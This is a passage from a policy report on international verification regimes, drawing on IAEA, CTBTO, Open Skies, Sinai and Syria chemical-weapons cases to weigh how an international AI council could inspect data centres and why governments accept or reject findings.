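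The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, thought the one-way rule went too far. When inspectors found suspicious equipment, they had routinely asked the country that supplied it for more information, and governments had used inspectors' discoveries to prosecute illegal exporters. Governments still helped inspectors under the rule. Blix later said that intelligence had been useful to UNMOVIC and had once led it to documents, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war.

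UN contracts would make an AI council's inspectors less dependent on their governments, but an inspector could still spy or talk after going home. Staffing rules also don't protect against an operation like the one the Post described, in which the technicians hid antennas in the equipment. A government that let the council install monitoring devices in its data centres would want to take some of them apart first.

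### Iran and the IAEA

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that the IAEA had been inspecting. In early July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials said a critical IAEA report had given the attackers a pretext, and some accused the agency of passing secrets to Israel. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that nobody could believe a report had caused the war, and that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

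Grossi's reply answers the charge about the pretext better than the charge about leaks, which outsiders have not been able to confirm. The attackers did not need the agency's help to find the main sites, since the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow had been publicly known for years, but inspectors' detailed knowledge of the sites could still have been useful to them.

The dispute had worsened by late 2026. A second war began on 28 February, with further strikes on nuclear sites. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency therefore could not say what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which it thought could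 make up to ten weapons if enriched further. In a report on 13 November it asked Iran to consider letting inspectors return gradually.

JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections would not resume while the United States was threatening to attack. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said on 15 November that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. Report's *Iran expects no change in cooperation with IAEA* (2026) records that a foreign ministry spokesman complained the same day that the agency had ignored the attacks on sites under its safeguards, but said Iran remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

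Whatever Iran's motives, Gharibabadi's suspicion points to a real problem. An honest inspector who described the damage at Fordow would tell the Board's members, including the United States, whether the bombs had worked, even if nothing leaked. Leaks were also a worry, because Washington had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran mentioned the reward when it asked the agency to keep its work confidential, according to The Insider's *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов*.

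But Iran would also have reason to refuse if it were hiding the uranium. Shortly before the 2025 war, it told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. A government would keep the location secret if it expected an air strike or if it planned to make a bomb there.

### What AI inspectors could leak

An AI inspector could learn several kinds of secret, depending on how much access the state allowed.

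| Secret | How an inspector might learn it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Copying files while testing an unreleased model | Run the model without paying to train it |
| Training methods | Reading code and logs, or talking to engineers | Improve its own models |
| Chips and their suppliers | Counting and identifying hardware | Estimate computing capacity, or cut off a supplier |
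| Data-centre locations and defences | Reading declarations and walking round the site | Plan sabotage or an air strike |
| Network weaknesses | Connecting test equipment or reading incident reports | Break in later |

The council could protect weights fairly well by banning electronic devices and searching inspectors as they left, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers. Training methods are harder to protect, because an engineer may be able to explain a valuable improvement in a few sentences that an inspector would remember.

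Inspectors could learn which cables, pumps and guards a data centre depends on. Satellites can already find large data centres, but they reveal much less about these details. The details matter more if rivals seriously consider sabotaging each other's projects, as *Superintelligence Strategy* expects them to. Inspection equipment could also expose a site's network. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that when rivals build infrastructure together, a partner could plant backdoors, or hidden ways in.

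The most damaging leak would differ between countries. The leading American companies keep their model weights secret, so theft would hurt them badly. Most leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so they would lose mainly their head start before release. China might worry more about inspectors counting its chips. The count could reveal a shortage, as inspection would have revealed Britain's empty stockpile, and the serial numbers could help Washington trace chips bought in violation of US export controls.

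AI also shares buildings and hardware with many other activities. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call AI an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so mixed that monitoring would intrude on both economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example with special hardware. Inspectors could then tell the two apart without examining everything, provided states did not disguise military systems as civilian ones.

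### Safety knowledge can also improve capabilities

Even if a government showed inspectors only its safety work, much of that work would also help a rival build better models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) makes a similar point about reliability, which safety research tends to improve and which would make an army more willing to use a model.

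Tests of dangerous abilities can also give away useful knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers need techniques for drawing out its full abilities, and a rival could use the same techniques on its own models. Thurnherr adds that leaked results can lead competitors to research they had not thought promising.

Thurnherr sorts information by whether the British and American AI institutes should share it with similar institutes in other countries. In her view, the two institutes could safely share testing standards and definitions of an incident, but should by default withhold model weights, secret training methods, test results for unreleased models and detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies. The withheld information includes much of what governments most want to learn about foreign developers. She was writing about a network led by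 the United States, so a council that included both Washington and Beijing would presumably have to be more cautious.

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could share some safety knowledge at relatively low risk by working together on verification methods and shared protocols. They point out that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. In such joint research, however, each side chooses what to show the other, while inspectors are useful largely because they can ask to see things the host would not have chosen to show.

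### What managed access could protect

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. However, the convention's detailed rules for managed access allow that state to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If it keeps inspectors out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not breaking the rules there.

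In a data centre, similar rules could protect weights, customers' files and training code. Inspectors could count the chips with the screens off and without connecting anything to the network. But they would still see the building's layout, cooling and security, and the council's records would show how much hardware the owner had.

Managed access would also hide much of what an AI inspector needs to check. The owner of a chemical plant can log off the computers while inspectors take samples from the pipes, but inspectors at a data centre need to examine the computers themselves. Chemists can test for a listed substance, but no equally simple test shows whether a chip has helped train a forbidden model. The convention also gives a state up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Some chemicals leave traces for longer than that, but an operator could stop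 a training run and delete its records in minutes. Technical methods that reveal less to inspectors might eventually solve part of this problem.

Random selection would work better for finding undeclared chips. Suppose a data centre has 100 rooms, five of them contain undeclared chips, and inspectors may open 20 rooms chosen at random. They have about a 68% chance of opening at least one of the five, even though they never see the other 80 rooms. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. But if the owner kept all the undeclared chips in one room, the chance of finding them would fall to 20%.

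Governments have hardly tested the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules against an unwilling host. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. The 1998 US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and forbids sending samples to laboratories abroad.

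## Which shared monitoring systems have governments joined and used?

Some governments that would never admit inspectors at short notice have accepted regular monitoring from the air or from fixed stations. Since the 1970s, they have received photographs and earthquake records collected by, or jointly with, states they distrusted. A proposal for an international satellite monitoring agency won wide support, but the agency was never created.

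### Sinai

After the October 1973 war, Egypt and Israel agreed to separate their armies in the Sinai. In a memorandum reproduced in the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the U.S. Government and the Government of Israel* (2015), the United States promised to photograph the area from the air about every ten days or two weeks and give the pictures to both sides. A second agreement, in September 1975, moved Israeli troops back behind the Giddi and Mitla passes and returned the Abu Rudeis oil fields to Egypt. The United States then added an early-warning mission on the ground. A White House memorandum, *Enrolled Resolution H.J. Res. 683*, gives its size as up to 200 civilians.

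The mission used sensors to detect movement near the passes. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, its job was to alert all the parties to any apparent violation, while UN peacekeepers enforced the rules. BICOM's *Interim Agreement between Israel and Egypt* notes that Egypt and Israel also each had an electronic surveillance station. These stations had a far greater range than the American sensors.

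The United States was not neutral. It had flown weapons to Israel during the war, and the same memorandum, as the Center for Israel Education records, committed it to opposing Soviet observers in Israeli-held areas, as well as observers from any country without diplomatic relations with Israel. Egypt probably accepted the Americans because it wanted its territory back and only they had enough influence over Israel to get it. President Anwar Sadat was also turning away from the Soviet Union and hoped for American aid. Israel had reason to prefer Americans to UN peacekeepers, who had left the Sinai in May 1967 because Egypt told them to, less than three weeks before war broke out. Egypt would find it harder to send Americans away while it was seeking their government's support.

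Neither side had to trust the Americans much, because both received the same photographs and each had its own station that might have exposed a serious lie. Both sides also revealed little, since the Americans were watching a strip of desert and not either country's arms factories.

The two sides still disagreed about what the pictures showed. The 1975 agreement allowed Egypt eight battalions in one zone, and Israel claimed Egypt had at least six more, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. UN observers, supported by American intelligence, counted three extra battalions and later only one. When one set of photographs was blurred, the newspaper Haaretz accused the Americans of blurring them to hide Egyptian troops. Israel eventually agreed that clouds had caused the blurring, and officers from both countries studied the next set together.

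Haaretz had some reason for its suspicion. The United States had brokered the agreement and wanted it to last, so it had a motive to overlook small violations. Letting Israeli officers help interpret the pictures dealt with that suspicion, but it did not make the United States neutral.

After the 1979 peace treaty, the Americans increased the flights to one a week, checked forces on the ground at least twice a month, made extra checks whenever either side asked, and reported the results to both, according to JTA. In 1982 a new peacekeeping body outside the UN, the Multinational Force and Observers, took over. The earlier mission had found mostly minor violations, which a joint commission settled. Monitoring probably made the peace easier to reach, but it's hard to say how much because both governments already wanted to end the conflict. The arrangement may have weakened since. In July 2025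 the newspaper Israel Hayom (2025) reported, citing an unnamed Israeli official, that the reconnaissance flights had stopped.

### The satellite agency that France proposed

In 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the world's reconnaissance satellites. The French Government (1978) told the UN in a memorandum that these satellites, especially military ones, had become very precise, and proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency that would use them on behalf of all countries. The General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to study the idea. Eighteen states, including both superpowers, abstained (Dorn, 1986, *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations*).

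The experts' study, later published as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency* (1983), found the agency feasible if it grew in stages. The agency would first interpret pictures supplied by states, then build ground stations to receive data directly from those states' satellites, and finally launch its own satellites. The study found nothing in international law to prevent this. It estimated that the agency's yearly cost, even with its own satellites, would be well under 1% of world arms spending. But the cheap first stage depended on pictures from the two governments that had abstained.

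Those governments had little to gain. Each could already watch the other, and their 1972 arms agreements protected national technical means and set up a commission where they could raise suspicions in private. An agency would have told them almost nothing new about each other, but it might have shown other countries where they were deploying their forces. The Soviet Union had also long insisted that verification be tied to a specific disarmament measure, and it treated broader monitoring as spying.

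Other governments liked the idea but did not commit to it. *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) found that support came first from neutral countries such as Sweden and Finland and from some NATO members, then from non-aligned developing countries, and by 1987 increasingly from communist countries. The United States still appeared opposed. *International verification arrangements* (Freedman and Schear, 1986) likewise describes an enthusiastic reception everywhere except among the superpowers.

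The 121 governments committed to nothing by voting for a study. If the experts' estimate was right, a few dozen of them could have paid for the agency, but they never did. In the early 1990s a group of Western European governments opened a more modest centre in Spain, which interprets satellite pictures for its members and now belongs to the European Union. The centre resembles the first stage of the French plan, but its members were allies and many already shared intelligence.

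### Open Skies

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's planes photograph their territory. Soviet leaders dismissed this as a plan for espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992. It came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

A member that wanted to fly over another had to give at least 72 hours' notice. The host could inspect the plane, put its own officers on board or insist on supplying the plane itself, but it could not close off part of its territory to protect secrets. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry but coarser than that of the best American spy satellites. Both states kept the images, and any other member could buy a copy.

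By 2020, members of the Open Skies Treaty had made more than 1,500 flights. The pictures showed the United States little that was new. But a country without spy satellites, such as Ukraine or Norway, got images of Russian bases that its own officers had helped take and that it could show to other members without asking permission. Under originator control, the United States would have attached conditions to a satellite picture of the same base or withheld it.

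The flights also served as public gestures. After Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait in November 2018, the United States and several allies made an extra flight over Ukraine. They presented it as a sign of support, and the pictures it produced were of little importance.

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and did so that November. It complained that Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres and barred them near the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. It also accused Russia of using its own flights to map American infrastructure that it might later attack. European members agreed with much of the complaint about restrictions but stayed, since they would lose more than the Americans if the treaty collapsed.

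Russia then asked the remaining members, most of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of its territory to Washington. It was not satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021, while it was massing troops around Ukraine. By then commercial satellites could show much of the build-up to anyone who bought the pictures, so the loss mattered less than it would have in 1992. Russia may have wanted a pretext for leaving, but its complaint would also apply to an AI council. A rule that only members may see the reports would do little to reassure China if the United States stayed out and Britain and Japan stayed in.

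### The test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot come into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine whose ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

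The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, has built its monitoring network anyway. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities. They detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the sea and the air, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. The facilities send their data to a centre in Vienna, where analysts compile bulletins of what the network has detected. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that 188 states had access to the data. Russia completed the last of its 32 facilities shortly after withdrawing its ratification, and it still sends their data to Vienna.

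The CTBTO does not decide whether anyone has broken the treaty. A clause in the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to the member states (Osugi 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). A government can also compare the CTBTO's data with records from its own instruments or from universities.

The CTBTO's monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. In 2013, governments had a first automatic estimate of the explosion's time, place and size little more than an hour after it happened, before North Korea announced it. The Security Council unanimously passed new sanctions after every test. The sanctions do not show that the data persuaded any government, because North Korea publicly claimed each test and no government had to choose between the CTBTO's findings and a denial.

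#### The dispute of 2026

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had concealed it by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty.

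Floyd replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He said the network had detected nothing on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this finding. He added that the network could detect tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tonnes. Five days later, according to China's Foreign Ministry (2026), a Chinese ambassador in Vienna quoted Floyd's statement to rebut the American charge.

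On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away, and that it was almost certainly an explosion. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* notes that the station belongs to the CTBTO's network. Floyd then said in a second statement that the network had detected "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart at that time. They were far below 500 tonnes, and he said nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

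Floyd's two statements are compatible, since a signal too weak to interpret does not indicate a nuclear test. But Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd mentioned the events only in the second statement. By then, China had spent a week citing the first statement as evidence of its innocence, which went beyond what Floyd had said.

Outside experts could not settle the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found a wave pattern that could come from an explosion or a small earthquake. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that the signal was weak and was recorded at a single station. That also made its source hard to locate. Floyd's coordinates put the events more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the old test site, according to Deep Cuts, a research project on arms control.

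*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German research institute SWP, leans more towards the American account. It places the event beneath the test site and suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the explosion. Floyd's locations for the two signals are almost 60 kilometres apart, which would rule out a collapse if they were exact, but they are based on only one station and may be badly wrong.

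The paper's argument about size is weaker. It starts from an American estimate that the event had an apparent size of 10 tonnes of TNT. Decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a cavity, can reduce the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. The true figure would then be 200 to 400 tonnes, which is too much for the conventional explosions that the treaty permits. But this assumes that the explosion was decoupled, which is part of what the United States has to prove. If it was not, 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive would be enough to explain the event. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) gives a factor of only about 5 to 10 for a tunnel-shaped cavity, which would make the total 50 to 100 tonnes.

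Kitov also shows how much the network's standard bulletin can miss. He searched three days of data from the region for signals that resembled those of earlier known events. The bulletin listed one event, which he considered too strong to be the alleged test. His method found 30 possible events, most of them during working hours, so mining or other industry probably caused many of them. Analysts have not yet reviewed these automatic detections. If most are real, a government with good seismologists can learn much more from the raw data than one that reads only the bulletin.

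The treaty provides ways to pursue such a suspicion, including formal requests for clarification and on-site inspections, but only once it comes into force. China and the United States are among the states that have kept it from doing so. Better monitoring stations nearby might also have helped. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from a Polish research institute, cites a 2020 American report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

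Neither government has moved. China's Foreign Ministry still called the charge groundless on 25 February, when a reporter asked about Floyd's second statement.

Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the United States had further intelligence, which it might be withholding to protect its sources. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with the alleged Chinese testing. SWP reported in August that the United States had still not paid its 2026 contribution to the CTBTO, whose data it had used to make its case.

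Better data have changed a government's assessment before. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had conducted a nuclear test at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used records from several countries to place the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and by November the CIA had accepted that it was not nuclear. Several stations had recorded that event, whereas the evidence in the 2020 dispute comes largely from one.

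### Do states without satellites value shared data most?

| System | Who collected the data | Who could receive them | Could states check for themselves? | Who stayed out or left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai | American planes and sensors | Egypt and Israel | Partly, with their own stations | The Soviet Union had no role |
| French satellite agency | Nobody, as it was never built | Its members, under the plan | Mainly the superpowers | Both superpowers abstained |
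| Open Skies | Members' planes, with the host's officers aboard | Any member | Yes, by flying their own missions | The United States left in 2020, Russia in 2021 |
| Test-ban network | Stations around the world | 188 signatories | Partly, with national or university instruments | India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed |

The satellite agency and Open Skies mostly fit the idea that states without satellites value shared data most. The superpowers declined to support the agency, and the United States was the first to leave Open Skies. Sinai fits less well, because Egypt and Israel had no satellites but did have other ways of watching, and they wanted the American presence at least as much as the pictures.

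The test-ban network fits even less well. The United States has its own system for detecting nuclear tests, yet it based its public case against China on data from a CTBTO station. Other governments could look up the same record, and citing it exposed no secret source. A country with excellent intelligence may therefore want shared data as evidence to show others, even when it learns nothing new from them. The calculation of what a council's information is worth to government B did not include this benefit.

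States without their own monitoring systems may also be unable to use the data they receive. Egypt could understand a photograph of a battalion, but few governments employ seismologists who could repeat Kitov's search. If an AI council sent out raw chip counts and power readings, the United States and China could probably learn more from them than Kenya could. The failure of the French agency suggests that many states value shared data less than they imply in speeches, at least when they would have to pay for it.

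### Do data travel further than findings?

Governments with serious disagreements have continued to exchange data. Russia still supplies data to the monitoring network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), and China and the United States both relied on the CTBTO in the same dispute. A seismic record is easier for a government to accept than a finding from a body that assigns blame, because the government can accept the record without admitting that anyone has broken a rule.

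But in February 2026 China quoted Floyd's judgement and never needed to discuss the seismic record. His statement was useful because it was short and came from the head of an international organisation. A finding that suits a government may therefore spread faster than the data behind it. Governments also treated "we detected no sign of a test" as "there was no test", despite the CTBTO's restraint. A council that reported no sign of an undeclared training run should expect governments to read its report the same way.

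The Open Skies Treaty gave its members images without conclusions about what they showed, but its two largest members still left. In the Sinai, photographs alone did not settle how many battalions Egypt had, so Israel and the United States had to start interpreting them together.

These four cases cannot establish a rule about either pattern, because they were chosen for being well known and differ in too many other ways. The Sinai mission watched two armies whose governments wanted to disengage, while the test-ban network covers the whole world and has never had the power to inspect a site. All four dealt with things that planes, satellites or seismometers can detect from a distance, which is rarely true of activity in an AI training run.

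## Why have governments rejected findings that did not suit them?

Every investigation leaves some doubts, so a government that dislikes a finding can nearly always give a technical reason for rejecting it, and that reason may even be sound. When the government made its decision, whom the finding harmed and what officials said in private are better evidence of its motive than the reason it gave. In the best-known cases, the government had already settled on a policy that the finding undermined, wanted to protect itself or an ally from blame, or distrusted the source.

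### Iraq in March 2003

On 7 March 2003, Hans Blix of UNMOVIC and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA, who led the inspections in Iraq, briefed the UN Security Council. Their inspectors had been back in the country for just over three months. The United States and Britain were preparing to invade on the grounds that Iraq was hiding banned weapons.

Blix gave a mixed account, according to the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003). His inspectors were getting into sites promptly and had found no sign of the mobile laboratories or underground factories that intelligence agencies had described. Iraq had started destroying missiles that flew further than the UN allowed. But it had handed over few new documents, and only 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC asked to interview privately had agreed to its terms. Blix could not call this the "immediate" cooperation the Council had demanded. He thought the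 remaining work would take months.

ElBaradei was more definite, saying that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which American officials thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets and produced designs, purchase records and committee minutes that supported this. The agency had also examined documents about a sale of uranium from Niger. It compared their format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were "not authentic".

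Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, thanked both men but said they had not answered the central question of whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm. If they had, he argued, they would be showing inspectors their weapons and nobody would need to search. He cited Blix's own 167-page list of unresolved issues as a record of Iraqi deceit. He said a European country had new information that Iraq's specifications for the tubes were too exact for rockets, but he did not mention the Niger documents. He also recalled that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme.

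Iraq could pass Powell's test only by volunteering evidence. A country that had destroyed its weapons but kept poor records would have failed, and more inspections that found nothing would not have helped.

American intelligence officers had meanwhile accepted part of what ElBaradei said. They wrote "We do not dispute" his conclusion about the documents in a memo of 11 March, which the CIA released as *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). The United States had given the IAEA the documents a month earlier, with a warning that it was unsure of them. Although the CIA accepted the finding, the administration neither endorsed it nor changed its plans.

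Five days after the memo, Vice-President Dick Cheney told NBC News that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong" (*Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney*, 2003). He pointed to the agency's record of missing or underestimating what Saddam Hussein was doing. The agency had missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, when it checked only declared sites. In 2003 its inspectors could go almost anywhere without notice, so that failure was weak evidence against the new finding.

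Cheney also explained why a better finding would not have changed his mind. He said Saddam would start again as soon as the world stopped paying attention, even if he had given up everything he had. The only acceptable outcome Cheney could think of was for Saddam to disarm completely and leave the country. No inspection report can remove this kind of obstacle, which Fearon calls a commitment problem.

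Blix (2003) recalled in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* that the inspectors left Iraq on 18 March and the war began the next day. That September, Cheney admitted he had been wrong to say that Iraq had "reconstituted" its nuclear weapons, but he still insisted that Saddam had possessed or developed weapons of mass destruction (Los Angeles Times, 2003). In a later interview about Iran, he called the IAEA an international body that most people wouldn't question, and the interviewer reminded him that he had questioned it over Iraq (Iran Watch, *Meet the Press Interview with Dick Cheney, US Vice President (Excerpts)*).

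### Rejecting one's own intelligence services

In June 2025 President Trump rejected an assessment by his own country's intelligence agencies, so distrust of foreigners cannot explain his decision. In March that year Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. When reporters asked Trump about this on 17 June, with Israel already bombing Iran, he said, "I don't care what she said," and added that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. Asked about the assessment again three days later, he said, "Well then my Intelligence Community is wrong." FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) sets out the exchange. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

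Gabbard's office said the two statements were "congruent", because a country can be close to a weapon without building one. This argument has some merit. Experts told FactCheck.org that Iran needed about a week to enrich enough uranium for a bomb but several more months to make a crude device. The same facts could alarm a president who looked at the uranium and reassure an analyst who was looking for an order to build a weapon. But the argument doesn't justify Trump's second answer, because the reporter had asked him specifically about building a weapon.

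The IAEA had reached much the same view as the American agencies. In a report dated 31 May, it said it had no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear weapons programme in Iran, though it was seriously concerned about the enriched uranium. Corroboration from an international body did not help the American analysts. A government may therefore reject the AI council's finding even when its own intelligence services agree with it.

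The political scientist Joshua Rovner says leaders can mistreat intelligence by neglecting it or by politicising it, which means pressing intelligence services to produce findings that support a policy. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), he argues that politicisation is most likely when leaders have publicly committed to a policy that important groups at home oppose. Intelligence is then useful for persuading critics because it has an air of secrecy and expertise. The pressure can range from a direct order to a hint about which answers are welcome.

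Iraq is one of Rovner's cases and fits his theory well. The Bush administration had publicly committed itself by the autumn of 2002 and needed support from Congress and voters. But the theory is about intelligence services that leaders control, and Washington could not tell ElBaradei what to conclude, so it argued with him. The theory also fits June 2025 less well. Trump was considering an attack that divided his supporters, which should have made his intelligence services' agreement valuable, but he simply said they were wrong.

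A better example came the following March, when the United States was again at war with Iran. Gabbard, who resigned that May, wrote in her testimony that Iran had made "no efforts" since the 2025 bombing to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium, but she left this out when she spoke to the Senate. She said she had been short of time, and Senator Mark Warner accused her of omitting what contradicted the president. The Spokesman-Review's *Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact* reports that she later confirmed the written version as the agencies' view, but said only the president could decide what counted as an imminent threat. If anyone did press her to drop the sentence, it achieved little, because her office had already published it.

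### Russia and the Syria investigation

In August 2015 the UN Security Council set up a team to establish who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. The team, called the Joint Investigative Mechanism, was a joint body of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia was the Syrian government's most powerful ally, but both it and the United States supported the idea, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. The investigators later blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the extremist group Islamic State for another.

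Their mandate was due to end in November 2017. On 24 October Russia vetoed a one-year extension, two days before the team was to report on a sarin attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the Council should read the report before voting. He promised that Russia would accept "clear, incontrovertible evidence" of guilt, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. The team blamed Syria in its report, and Russia rejected the findings.

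Russia complained mainly that investigators had not visited the sites and could not show who had handled each piece of evidence at every stage. These objections had some merit, since samples that pass through unknown hands can be tampered with. Russia's draft resolution would have sent a team to Khan Shaykhun and the Shayrat airbase, and China, Egypt and Bolivia also wanted visits. The investigators replied that too much time had passed and that the sites were too dangerous.

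| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Extend for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Extend for a year (American draft) | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November 2017 | Extend with new methods (Russian draft) | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November 2017 | Extend for 30 days (Japanese draft) | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

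The last vote makes it hard to believe that Russia objected only to the team's methods. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* records that Russia also vetoed a 30-day extension, which would have kept the team in place while members argued about how it should work. Russia may have feared that a short extension would only postpone a defeat on methods. But its draft had also praised Syria's "full and profound cooperation", which is odd wording for a state that only wanted a stricter investigation.

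The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate* reports that Nebenzia compared the affair with Iraq, where he said an American representative had deliberately misled the world nearly 15 years earlier. The comparison was effective with governments that remembered Powell. But it is a rather weak argument for closing down an international investigation, because the international inspectors had been closer to the truth about Iraq than the American government had.

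### A replacement that Russia could not veto

For several months nobody had authority to say who was responsible for new attacks. The OPCW could establish that someone had used chlorine or sarin, but not who. Its head called this a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018). Britain then took the matter to a conference of the convention's members, where a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and no state has a veto. Thirty countries co-sponsored Britain's draft. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, opponents proposed five amendments, all of which failed, and Burundi put forward a rival text.

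OPCW members adopted the British draft on 27 June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. The decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), required OPCW staff to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In it, members also condemned Syria for the attacks described in the old team's reports. Newstalk covered the vote under the headline *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship* (2018). Russia had closed the team but could not stop other states from endorsing the team's findings.

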